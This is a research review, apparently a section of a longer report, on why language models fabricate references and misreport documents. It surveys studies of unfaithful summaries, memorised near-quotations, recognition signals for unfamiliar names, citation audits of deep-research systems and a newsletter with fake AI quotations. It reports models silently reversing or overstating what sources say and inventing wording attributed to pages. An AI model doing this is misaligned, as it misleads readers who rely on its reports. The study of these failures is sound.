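Post-training may also cause models to misreport sources. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a document contradicts what a model has learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, which averaged 264 words and were presented as the findings of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the central claim. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs. The claims covered health and scientific misinformation, stereotypes, simple facts, mathematics and contested questions.

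Each of 22 models had to summarise the documents in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate note that the claim might be wrong. Another language model judged the summaries, and the majority of five human raters agreed with it on all 100 summaries in a sample.

All the models reported agreeable claims more faithfully than disagreeable ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. They reported the agreeable versions almost perfectly, so they were able to summarise the texts. The gap was close to zero on contested questions, where a model has no settled view.

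Zahraei and colleagues report that preference training widened the gap left by supervised training in three released series, from 6.3 to 26.1 points in Tülu 3 8B, from 4.2 to 31.2 in Tülu 3 70B and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo 3 7B. The kind of error also changed. On documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims, the 70B model's share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that stated the opposite of the document, without any warning, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A reader of such a summary would think that a study had recommended putting infants on their backs when it had recommended the opposite.

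These misreports increased most when the models learned from preferences, whereas the fabricated references in Naboulsi's work increased most when models learned from examples. The two problems may therefore have separate causes within post-training, and removing one cause might leave the other in place.

### How far safety training explains the misreports

Zahraei and colleagues suspected that the gap came from training examples that teach models to avoid harmful content, so they post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without those examples. After preference training, the gap was 21.8 points with the examples and 20.2 without them. The reduction was small because removing the examples improved faithfulness by 7.5 points on the unsafe and prejudiced claims but made it slightly worse on facts and mathematics. Safety training therefore explains part of the problem, and the rest seems to come from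 models favoring what they have learned over what they read.

They also examined the reward model that the Allen Institute built for Tülu 3, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. It generally scored faithful summaries higher than unfaithful ones, but it did so in 97.4% of comparisons on contested questions and only 78.6% on safety topics. A second way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result, so this is weak evidence about the reward.

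Some of the "unfaithful" summaries are not misreports in the sense used here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but it declined to summarise 46.6% of the documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims and reversed only 1.3%. Those refusals account for more than half of its failures. Replacing "confirmed" with "claims" also counted as a failure, although many editors would approve of that change.

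The artificial documents matter too. When seven models summarized 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, they were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of cases. Most of these failures softened the claim, and only 2 of 4,592 responses across two kinds of prompt silently reversed it. The reversals may depend on a false claim being stated in the confident language of a scientific institution.

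An instruction to report only what the document states helped most models, but it made five of the fifteen worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and added a separate warning. The instruction ruled out such warnings, and the model's faithfulness fell.

### Changing only the reward

Comparing models from successive training stages can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the examples, the training method and the amount of training also change. To isolate it, researchers would have to train several copies of one model on the same questions, with the same method, and change only what earns a reward.

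Zahraei and colleagues came close to this for misreports. They rebuilt the preference pairs to favor the faithful summary of a disagreeable document, then repeated only the preference stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The choice of preferences clearly matters, but training a model directly on a task could improve its performance whatever caused the original errors.

For fabricated references, a student project at Stanford supplies part of the experiment. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, already post-trained by Meta, with a program that looked up each reference in Crossref and OpenAlex. The reward was:

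R = (V − 2F)/N − 0.1 × k/S

Here V is the number of references the program could verify, F is the number it could not, and N is the total. S is the number of sentences, and k is how many of them have no citation. An answer with no references scored −1.

After 750 training steps, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% on 40 medical questions that Goyal had kept out of training. The number of references per answer hardly changed (7.2 before, 7.7 after), so the model did not improve by citing less. Further training brought no more improvement. On one specialised question, the model cited famous papers on other subjects, because the reward depended on whether a paper existed, not whether it was relevant. The result comes from a single series of runs on one small test set.

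The model could have scored higher by citing nothing: even at its best point its average reward was −1.31, while an answer with no references earned −1. Under this rule, references raise the reward only if more than a third of them are real, and fewer than a quarter were at that point. Perhaps the model left references out so rarely that training had little chance to reinforce leaving them out. If so, even a reward that penalises fabrication may fail to undo the habit of always supplying a source.

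Goyal's experiment shows that rewarding real references can reduce fabrication, but it does not show that careless rewards caused the fabrication. To test that, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model with a reward for every reference, real or not, and a third with rewards for following instructions that never involve references. If careless rewards are the cause, fabrication should rise mainly in the second copy. If training a model to follow instructions is enough, fabrication should also rise in the third copy when a user asks for sources. The researchers would have to count fabrications per reference as well as per answer, because otherwise a model that only cites more would appear less accurate.

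## What a model remembers of a text, and whether it can tell when it does not know

Training can teach a model to leave out sources it has not stored only if something in the model distinguishes them from the sources it has stored. If such a signal exists, developers can reward the model for acting on it, and fabrication looks like a training problem. Without one, rewards can only change how often the model declines overall, and structural explanations become more plausible, especially the one based on next-token prediction. Naboulsi's probe separated real from fabricated references in one small model, which suggests that there is a signal, though a model doesn't necessarily use all the information a researcher can read from it.

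### Exact wording and near-copies

A model stores wording as high probabilities for the next token, and its chance of reproducing a quotation exactly is the product of these probabilities. If a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the whole passage about 60% of the time. This falls to 8% at 0.95 per token and 0.5% at 0.9. Repetition in the training text raises the probabilities, so a model can recite a famous passage but tends to make small changes to a rarer one.

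*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers gave base models 50 tokens from a text in their training data and calculated the probability that the model would continue with the next 50, either exactly or with up to five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. Changing just two tokens allows more than a trillion variants, too many to add up one by one. Their program therefore builds the continuation token by token, keeps the 20 most probable partial versions at each step, and adds up the probabilities of the finished versions that are close enough. The true probability may be higher than this total, because the program may drop some close variants along the way.

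A passage counts as recoverable if this total is at least 0.001. A single continuation reaches that threshold only if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.87. As a control, the researchers tested a book from 2025, which could not have been in the Llama models' training data, and none of its passages qualified. The table shows the results for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. The passages overlap heavily because a new one starts every 20 characters.

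| Book | Passages tested | Recoverable exactly | Recoverable exactly or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 13,390 | 20.3% | 32.3% |
| *Winnie the Pooh* | 6,152 | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| *Orlando* | 21,822 | 0.3% | just over 0.4% |

Cooper and colleagues did not test why the books differ. People probably quote *The Great Gatsby* online far more often than *Orlando*, so repetition could explain the difference.

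For 1,606 of the *Gatsby* passages, only the altered versions made the passage recoverable. In 1,289 of these the exact text had a probability of zero, because the software considered only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step and the exact text required a different one. This might suggest that the model had remembered the book wrongly, but the published examples are mostly harmless:

- In one *Gatsby* passage, the researchers' copy of the book had the misprint "whe Daisy", and the model wrote "when Daisy".
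- Another *Gatsby* passage differed by a single space.
- In *Winnie the Pooh*, "honey-comb" became "honeycomb".
- Two passages from *Orlando* differed in punctuation. Virginia Woolf wrote neither of them, since at those points her novel quotes an essay by Joseph Addison and *Gulliver's Travels*. The model may have learned both from copies of the older works.

In one example, another model, OLMo 2 13B, changed the content of a Wikipedia sentence about the Academy Awards by replacing "Executive Committee" with "Award Committee". Even this may not be a false memory, because Wikipedia's editors reuse the sentence from year to year and an older page may have had the model's wording.

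The study is therefore good evidence that models retain near-copies, but it doesn't show that they retain only the gist of other passages, because a paraphrase would differ by more than five tokens and would not count. It is still plausible that a model keeps a writer's usual opinions after losing the wording, which would explain why a writer might find an invented quotation attributed to him consistent with his work.

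The test was also easier than a request for a quotation, because the model was given 50 tokens of the real text to start from. The models are old, since Llama 2 dates from 2023. The number of *Gatsby* passages recoverable only in altered form rose from 76 in the version with 7 billion weights to 1,606 in the largest, so current models may well retain more.

Near-copies make a model's confidence an unreliable check on whether a quotation is exact. In the "honeycomb" passage, the close variants had a combined probability of 64% and the exact text had none. A check based on confidence in the wording would therefore give little reason to remove the quotation marks.

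### Recognising authors it cannot recall

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models remember who wrote a paper, instead of its wording. The study used 9,108 papers from eight scientific fields, published no later than 2019 and sorted by number of citations. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received a paper's title and year and had to list its authors. The error score is the number of invented and missing names divided by the number of distinct names in the real and generated lists combined. If a paper has three authors and the model gives two of them and one invented name, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

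For papers with at most two citations, all three models got almost every name wrong, with error scores above 0.98. For the most cited papers, the score fell to 0.17 for Claude and 0.36 for the other two. Each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of an error by about a third, after adjustment for field, year, title length and number of authors. The researchers also searched two large open collections of training text and found that highly cited papers generally appear there more often. The results therefore support the theory that rare facts cause errors. However, the prompt allowed only a list of names, so the scores don't measure how often a chatbot would give false authors without being asked for names.

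Zhong and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same papers. Each question offered the correct author list and three others, all teams of the same size from the same field. For papers with at most two citations, the model scored 79% after a correction for guessing, although it could recall almost none of their authors. The researchers conclude that the model often has the information but fails to retrieve it.

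But a model could pick the right author list without having stored the paper, for example because it associates one of the authors with the subject. The researchers tried to rule this out with harder choices. When they replaced an author with a real collaborator of the paper's first author, accuracy fell but stayed far above chance. In another version, each wrong list shared all but one of the true authors, and accuracy hardly changed. That result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because if each wrong list replaced a different author, the right list would be the only one without a name missing from all the others, and the model could find it by comparing the options.

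This kind of recognition is also not enough for a model to decline to give a reference when it should. A model passes the test if the right list seems more familiar than the three others, but when it writes a reference, it has only its own candidate and must judge whether that one is familiar enough.

### A default refusal that a familiar name switches off

Researchers at Anthropic have traced how one model makes a judgement of roughly this kind. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces the work for general readers. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found this sequence:

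1. When a user asks a question, features that lead to a reply such as "I can't answer that" are active by default.
2. If the question contains a name that the model has met often, features for known people and things become active too.
3. These features suppress the default refusal, and the model answers.
4. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the refusal, and the model declines.

VentureBeat explains that the circuit can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers reproduced this error artificially. They asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, and it declined to answer. When they injected a signal of familiarity into the network and asked the same question, Claude began to hallucinate.

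Suppose a user asks for an article by a historian whose name appears in hundreds of reviews and conference programmes in the training text, but whose titles the model has not stored. The familiar name suppresses the model's refusal, so it generates a likely title by next-token prediction. It would have declined if the historian had been unknown, and it would probably have had a real title if she had been famous. On this account, the risk of fabrication is greatest for half-familiar authors. Zhao and colleagues' finding that real researchers named in unmatched references had unusually many publications is consistent with this, though prolific authors would come up more often in any case.

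The account explains ordinary requests for references less well. In the tests described earlier, models fabricated most on obscure subjects, where an unfamiliar name should have left the refusal in place, and most models hardly ever declined. This may be because such requests seldom name an author. A request for three sources on coronary stents contains only familiar terms, which may suppress the refusal from the start, and no unfamiliar title appears until the model writes one. This explanation is inferred from the circuit, and testing it would require tracing the same features while a model writes a reference list.

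### Where the signal comes from

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found the recognition signal in the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, which suggests that post-training did not create it. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

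To find features, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a large stock. They scored each pattern by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown entities that did. A pattern active on 90% of known and 5% of unknown entities would score 0.85. The best patterns worked for all four types of entity. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

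The researchers then changed these patterns in the chat version of the smaller model while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that pattern from the network greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the "known" pattern reduced them slightly. The "unknown" pattern also weakened the parts of the attention mechanism that normally retrieve facts about a name.

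Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training linked refusal to a recognition signal the model already had. This counts against the strongest version of the argument from next-token prediction, in which the training objective gives a model no way to tell what it has learned from what it is making up. A recognition signal helps a model predict text, because the model can use particular facts after a familiar name but can only make a general guess after an unfamiliar one.

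The experiment has two weaknesses that matter for references. The researchers discarded every entity about which the model got only one fact right, which left out many of the half-familiar names that seem most likely to cause fabrication. They also needed a push about twice the size of the network's normal activity at that point. They compared it with equally strong pushes using random patterns, so the effect is not mere disruption, but the signal may have much less influence at its natural strength. The effects were also smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

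Zhong and colleagues found a related signal for papers in two newer open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2. They recorded each model's internal numbers after it had read the question but before it named any authors. A simple formula using these numbers explained about 60% of the variation in the papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for the words of the title alone. The models therefore contain a fair estimate of how well known a paper is before they begin to answer, and they gave many more wrong authors for papers with low estimates.

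The figure of 60% probably overstates the signal. The researchers deliberately sampled the whole range from uncited to famous papers, but 79% of the 1.9 million papers they drew from had fewer than 33 citations, and small differences among those are presumably harder to detect. When the researchers suppressed the signal, the models made more errors on papers they otherwise got right, which links the signal to recall. It is unknown whether the signal could also have led the models to decline to answer, because they did not have that option.

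### Asking the same question again

Researchers can also look for signs of doubt without examining a model's internals, by asking it the same question several times. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal (2023) applied this method to references. The tester repeatedly asks the model who wrote a work it has cited, each time without showing it the earlier answers, and compares the lists of names. Models up to GPT-4 often gave inconsistent lists for invented references and accurate ones for real references. Agrawal argues that, in this sense, a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference.

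Farquhar and colleagues proposed a more general measure, *semantic entropy*, in *Nature*, in 2024. Software collects several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same, so that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" count as one answer. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the measure is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If nine answers out of ten name the same author and one names another, the entropy H is 0.33. If all ten name different authors, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is picking answers more or less at random. The measure cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, such as a widely copied mistake in its training text or a well-established but slightly wrong version of a quotation.

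In later models, consistency across repeated answers still helps distinguish correct answers from errors, as Naser's repeated runs and the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues showed. But about a third of GPT-5's errors passed the two-answer check because both attempts gave the same answer.

Repeated questions about authors may work less well, because models often invent coauthors even for real papers, and a real paper will fail the test if the invented names change with each attempt. Comparing only first authors would help, but Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed the first author in 42% of the answers where it named at least one author correctly. A failed test therefore means the model has stored little about the paper, which is a reason to look the paper up, not proof that it doesn't exist.

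These methods also rely on software outside the model to collect the answers and compare them. A model writing a single reply has no access to the other replies it might have given. It would need some internal signal of how much those replies would vary, and training would have to connect that signal to the decision whether to answer.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model may fail to use a fact even when it has clearly stored it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and had the model choose between the two names. In their example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. It may still pick Einstein, because his name appears with relativity so often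 that the association outweighs the "not".

Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to answer with just a name. In many cases, a model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts but still chose the wrong scientist.

Hu and colleagues argue mathematically that the more frequent association determines the model's answer. Their argument assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which nearly assumes the result. The experiment is more convincing. It tests a choice between two names, not the writing of references, but a model that fails to use a fact it can state when asked could also fail to use a faint sign that a title is unfamiliar.

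Even an imperfect signal would be useful if a model acted on it. Suppose that 30 of 100 references are fabricated, and that a signal flags 80% of the fabricated ones and 20% of the real ones. A model that left out everything flagged would give 62 references, 6 of them fabricated. The fabrication rate would fall from 30% to about 10%, but the model would also leave out 14 of the 70 real references.

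GPT-5-mini's refusals on short factual questions roughly fitted this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.8's refusals in the biomedical test did not. The evidence is strongest for a signal of whether a name or a paper is familiar, and that signal may be enough to decide whether to answer a question about a film or a basketball player. The evidence is much weaker for a signal about the details of a citation, such as the fourth author or the exact words of a sentence. The structural explanations remain more plausible for these details, because training cannot reward a model for acting on a difference that its network does not represent.

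## Whether models report a document accurately when it is in front of them

A model that can read a document can copy even facts it has never stored, so any remaining errors must have a cause other than missing knowledge. The model may fail to find the right passage, or find it and copy it badly. Parametric memory may override the document, as seems to have happened in the summaries that Zahraei and colleagues studied. Post-training may also have taught the model to rewrite what it reads, even inside quotation marks.

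### How a model copies, and what competes with copying

In a transformer, only attention can move information from one position in the text to another, so copying depends on it. Attention is divided into many units called heads. Suppose a document contains "should be counseled about the benefits" and the model has just written "should be counseled". Some heads find that phrase in the document and raise the probability of the word that followed it, "about". In 2024 Wu and colleagues named these *retrieval heads*. They found that only a small share of heads are of this kind, and that switching them off made models miss facts in long texts and invent answers.

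Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which researchers generally regard as the main store of parametric memory. Both components add to the same set of numbers:

x′ = x + a + f

Here x is the network's state before the layer, a is what attention adds, f is what the feed-forward network adds, and x′ is the state after the layer. The state after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token. Once the network has added a and f together, nothing marks which part came from the document.

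Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying adds 4 points to the score of the document's word "counseled", while the model's general phrasing patterns add 1 point to "advised". If these are the only candidates, the usual formula gives "counseled" a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or 95%. If copying adds only 2 points, perhaps because the document is long and contains several similar passages, the probability falls to 73%. A quotation with three such choices would then be exact 39% of the time instead of 86%. After one substitution, the model's text no longer matches the document, so the retrieval heads may be less able to locate the next word to copy, and more substitutions may follow.

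An earlier method, ReDeEP, measured the two components separately and attributed hallucination mainly to overreliance on parametric memory. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) tested whether such overreliance also explains wrong citations. They had two small Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, with a source number after each sentence. A larger model then judged whether the numbered document supported the sentence. It judged 93 of the 3-billion-parameter model's 301 citations unsupported, and 107 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 572.

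In both models, f was larger for correct citations than for wrong ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reliance on memory caused the wrong citations. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory helps by confirming what the model reads. Alternatively, familiar claims may be easier to match to the right document. The researchers measured the activity without changing it, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

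They also argue that the two components reinforce each other in the smaller model but supply different information in the larger one. The claim about the larger model is doubtful because only one of the three statistical classifiers they used supports it. With the other two, correct citations went with closer agreement between the components, as in the smaller model. The best detector for the larger model gave a wrong citation a higher risk score than a correct one 73.7% of the time, where chance is 50%, but only a third of the citations it flagged were wrong.

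FACTUM is therefore evidence against the idea that a model's memory only interferes with its use of the document. But FACTUM examines how a model chooses which source number to cite, and copying a sentence word for word may work differently.

### Exact quotations that do not support the claim

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested directly whether models copy text accurately. They wrote 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and gave 14 models the same relevant sections of the guidelines. The models had to follow each clinical claim with a short quotation copied from a named section. A program then searched that section for the quotation, ignoring differences in capitals, dashes and similar formatting, and allowing an ellipsis in the middle.

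For each claim with a genuine quotation, another model judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts, and they agreed with it about as well as with each other. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Quotations found in the named section | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | The same, after a search for missing evidence |
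|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The leading models copied almost perfectly. All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotations passed. This is strong evidence against the view that attention, or training by next-token prediction, makes misquotation unavoidable when the text is available. But the conditions were favourable. The prompt required exact wording, a much stronger instruction than a user gives by asking for "a summary with some good quotes". The sections were also fairly short and nearly always contained the answer.

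About three in ten of Haiku's quotations failed, even though it could reason step by step before answering. The program searched only the section the model named, so some of the failures may be accurate quotations attributed to the wrong section.

An exact quotation did not always support the whole claim. Opus 5 told a clinician that a patient should take low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation beneath it was genuine and supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention the 12 weeks. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the supplied sections for evidence of such missing details. It found the evidence for 316 of the 347 Opus 5 claims that included a detail missing from the quotation.

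So the figure of 37.1% mostly reflects quotations that were too short, not false claims about the guidelines. After the search, 98 of Opus 5's 658 claims remained without full support:

- 13 had no quotation.
- 31 contained an addition for which the search found no evidence.
- 54 overstated the quotation, for instance by turning "should" into "must", extending advice for diabetic patients to everyone, or presenting an association as a cause.

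The 54 overstatements, about 8% of all claims, are the clearest misreports. In each, the model copied the right words but overstated their meaning in its own sentence. The judge found no outright contradictions for Opus 5 and at most one for any other model.

Part of the difference between models comes from style. Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and a longer sentence needs more evidence. But even among claims of fewer than 25 words, Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3%, against 81.0% for GPT-5.4. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for quotations that supported every point, most models improved somewhat, and their copying stayed about as accurate as before.

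### Words that are not on the page

A model that copies well on request may still invent wording when it has to judge what a page says. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, and gave 14 model configurations the citing passage and the text of the cited page. Each configuration had to say whether the page supported the passage and explain why. Verma altered some of the citations by replacing the cited case with another. In the hardest tests, Verma kept the case and changed only the page number, so the supplied page usually dealt with a different point from the same dispute.

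The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the cited page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages in the opinions but also rejected 11.6% of valid citations.

One passage quoted an appeal court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma replaced the correct page, 364, with page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the wrong page and wrote that it "explicitly says" that "we must consider an alleged misrepresentation within the context in which it was communicated", though the page contains no such statement. In roughly two thirds of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, its explanation attributed wording to the page that was not there.

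The invented sentence closely resembles the one in the citing passage, which was also in the context window, so GPT-5 may have reworded the lawyer's claim and attributed it to the page. The words could also come from another page of the case, a published opinion that the model may partly remember. Verma established only that they are missing from the page supplied, but under either explanation the model misreported that page.

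A text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the hardest examples contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words did not appear anywhere on the page. Verma then told the models to look for quoted words, and not to write that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. With this instruction, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in the opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of valid citations, up from 11.6%. The instruction therefore made it more likely to reject citations in general, as well as somewhat better at telling wrong pages from right ones.

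The labels in Verma's test have some noise. Three legal analysts agreed with them in 84% to 88% of a small sample, so some of the "wrong" pages may support the passage. The test also measures how well models check citations, not how well they cite sources when writing. It bears on the cause mainly because the models seem to respond to a page's subject instead of its exact content. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fewest valid citations (4.1% in the opinions) but also caught the fewest wrong pages (36.5%), so a model that seldom raises false alarms may simply accept most citations.

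### A right answer from the wrong place

Models can also take a fact from a document correctly and then point to the wrong part of it. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 40 pages. The models saw the pages as images and had to answer each question and draw a box around the evidence. An answer passed the strict test only if it was right and the boxed region supported it.

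GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but only 59.0% of its responses passed the strict test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 86.1 for answers and 76.0% on the strict test. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well, at 85.9, but passed the strict test only 17.5% of the time. (The answer score is an average mark and the strict score is a share of questions, so the difference between them is not an exact error rate.)

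Badly placed box edges accounted for only 1% to 5% of the failures that Ma and colleagues analysed, while a wrong page or a wrong element, such as a different paragraph or table, accounted for 35% to 52%. Most of the rest were wrong answers. Still, a model might be able to identify the paragraph it used but not give its coordinates. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) addresses this by letting models quote their evidence and then using software to find the quoted words on the page.

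A model could also answer from memory and then choose a region that looks suitable. Ma and colleagues removed questions that one large Qwen model could answer without the documents, which reduces this possibility but doesn't exclude it for models that know more. Part of the difficulty is finding the passage. When the researchers gave four smaller models only the pages with the evidence, answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points, and replacing a set of documents with the single relevant one raised scores by 5 to 13 points.

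These results fit the way attention and memory combine inside the network. Attention can bring a figure from page 12 into the answer without leaving a reliable record of the page it came from. When the model later has to name the source, it may have to search for it again, and it may choose another page on the same subject. This would be a structural cause. But the large gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, which gave equally good answers, suggests that training can do much to overcome it.

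### Research systems that read many pages

The task is harder for "deep research" systems, in which a model searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited reports by 14 models. Software paired each sentence with its link, opened the page, and had a language model judge whether the page supported the sentence.

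For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39% of GPT-5 Mini's statements, the lowest rate, 48% of GPT-5.4's, and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's, the highest. Onweller and colleagues call this measure factual accuracy, but it tests whether models misreport their sources, since an unsupported statement may still be true.

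Several features of the audit probably make the rates look worse than they are:

- A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, if the fact was absent, or if the judge was uncertain.
- A link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every preceding sentence without a link of its own, including any that the model meant as comment.
- The judge considered each link separately, so a sentence that drew one fact from each of two pages could fail on both.

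The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions Onweller and colleagues mention, because the success rates they report fit 30 questions per model but not 130.

Other audits give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one based on 100 research tasks, in which the linked pages supported 78% of the citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. It also cites an audit in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These results vary too much for a single percentage to describe how often such systems misreport their sources. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which covers financial reports, the evaluators could not verify 10% to 20% of claims from the sources given. One report stated that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into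 Amazon in February 2024, but linked to the authority's page, which gives the date as 3 November.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls a model could make, which is more informative about the cause. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine mixes up their contents. That is plausible, but they don't report how many citations each percentage is based on. Longer searches may also lead to reports with more general statements, which the audit's rules would count as unsupported.

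The model writing the report may also never see the source pages. In the system examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), the writer works from a plan, short notes by several "researcher" models, and a list of checked links. The instructions to the human annotators warn that a sentence may draw only on a source's title. In a system like this, a wrong date could enter when a researcher model reads the page, when it shortens its notes, or when the writer combines them. A low score for the finished report is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a model copies from text it can see.

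### News answers and quotations that reached print

The largest study of news has the same limitation, because the assistants had to find articles as well as report them. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the study. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

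The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, according to the press release from the EBU (2025). In 31% of answers the attribution was missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The assistants had improved somewhat since a smaller BBC study earlier in the year.

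These headline figures don't count altered quotations separately. In a case from March 2026, such quotations appeared in a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, who was writing it as a fellow in "journalism and society" at the publisher Mediahuis. NRC found fake quotations in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since October 2025, and Mediahuis suspended him, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026).

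Vandermeersch had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's NotebookLM to summarise long reports, and trusted the results. Euronews (2026) reports that some of the quotations do not appear in the news articles and scientific studies he named as their sources. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed they had never made the statements.

The case looks like misquotation of documents that the models had in front of them, but his own account allows for the possibility that he turned some of the models' paraphrases into quotations himself. He wrote that the systems had invented quotations. He also said, in a statement carried by Briefly's *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes*, that he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation. For example, a summary might have said, without quotation marks, that a researcher considers a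 policy dangerous, and he might have turned this into direct speech. Published reports don't include the summaries, so they can't show how often a model added the quotation marks and how often he did. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), about the article the site withdrew in February, states outright that an AI tool generated the fabricated quotations.

### Weak copying or learned rewriting

When a model has the text, little should lead it to invent a work, and it can copy the author, title and date if the document gives them. Research systems still produce a few fabricated links. The best models almost never misquote short passages when the prompt demands exact words. Misreports are more persistent. Models overstate what a passage says, attribute a fact to the wrong page, and describe a page as supporting a claim only because it deals with the same subject.

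The remaining misquotations could come from weak copying, in which the network fails to track its position in the document or confuses similar passages. They could also come from learned rewriting, in which the network can copy but post-training has made smoother wording more likely. Haiku 4.5 copied much less accurately than Opus 5, but it is smaller and older, and Anthropic may have trained it differently, so comparing them doesn't show which cause is responsible.

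To separate them, researchers could write new documents that no model has seen, with some sentences in awkward but correct English. They would then take one of the open model series that Naboulsi studied and test the base model and each of its post-trained versions on the same passages. Each model would first receive the opening words of a quotation and continue it. The researchers would then feed it the true quotation one word at a time and record the probability it gave to each next word, so that an early error could not cause later ones.

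| Observation | Expected if copying is weak | Expected if rewriting is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's quotations | Already inaccurate | Mostly exact |
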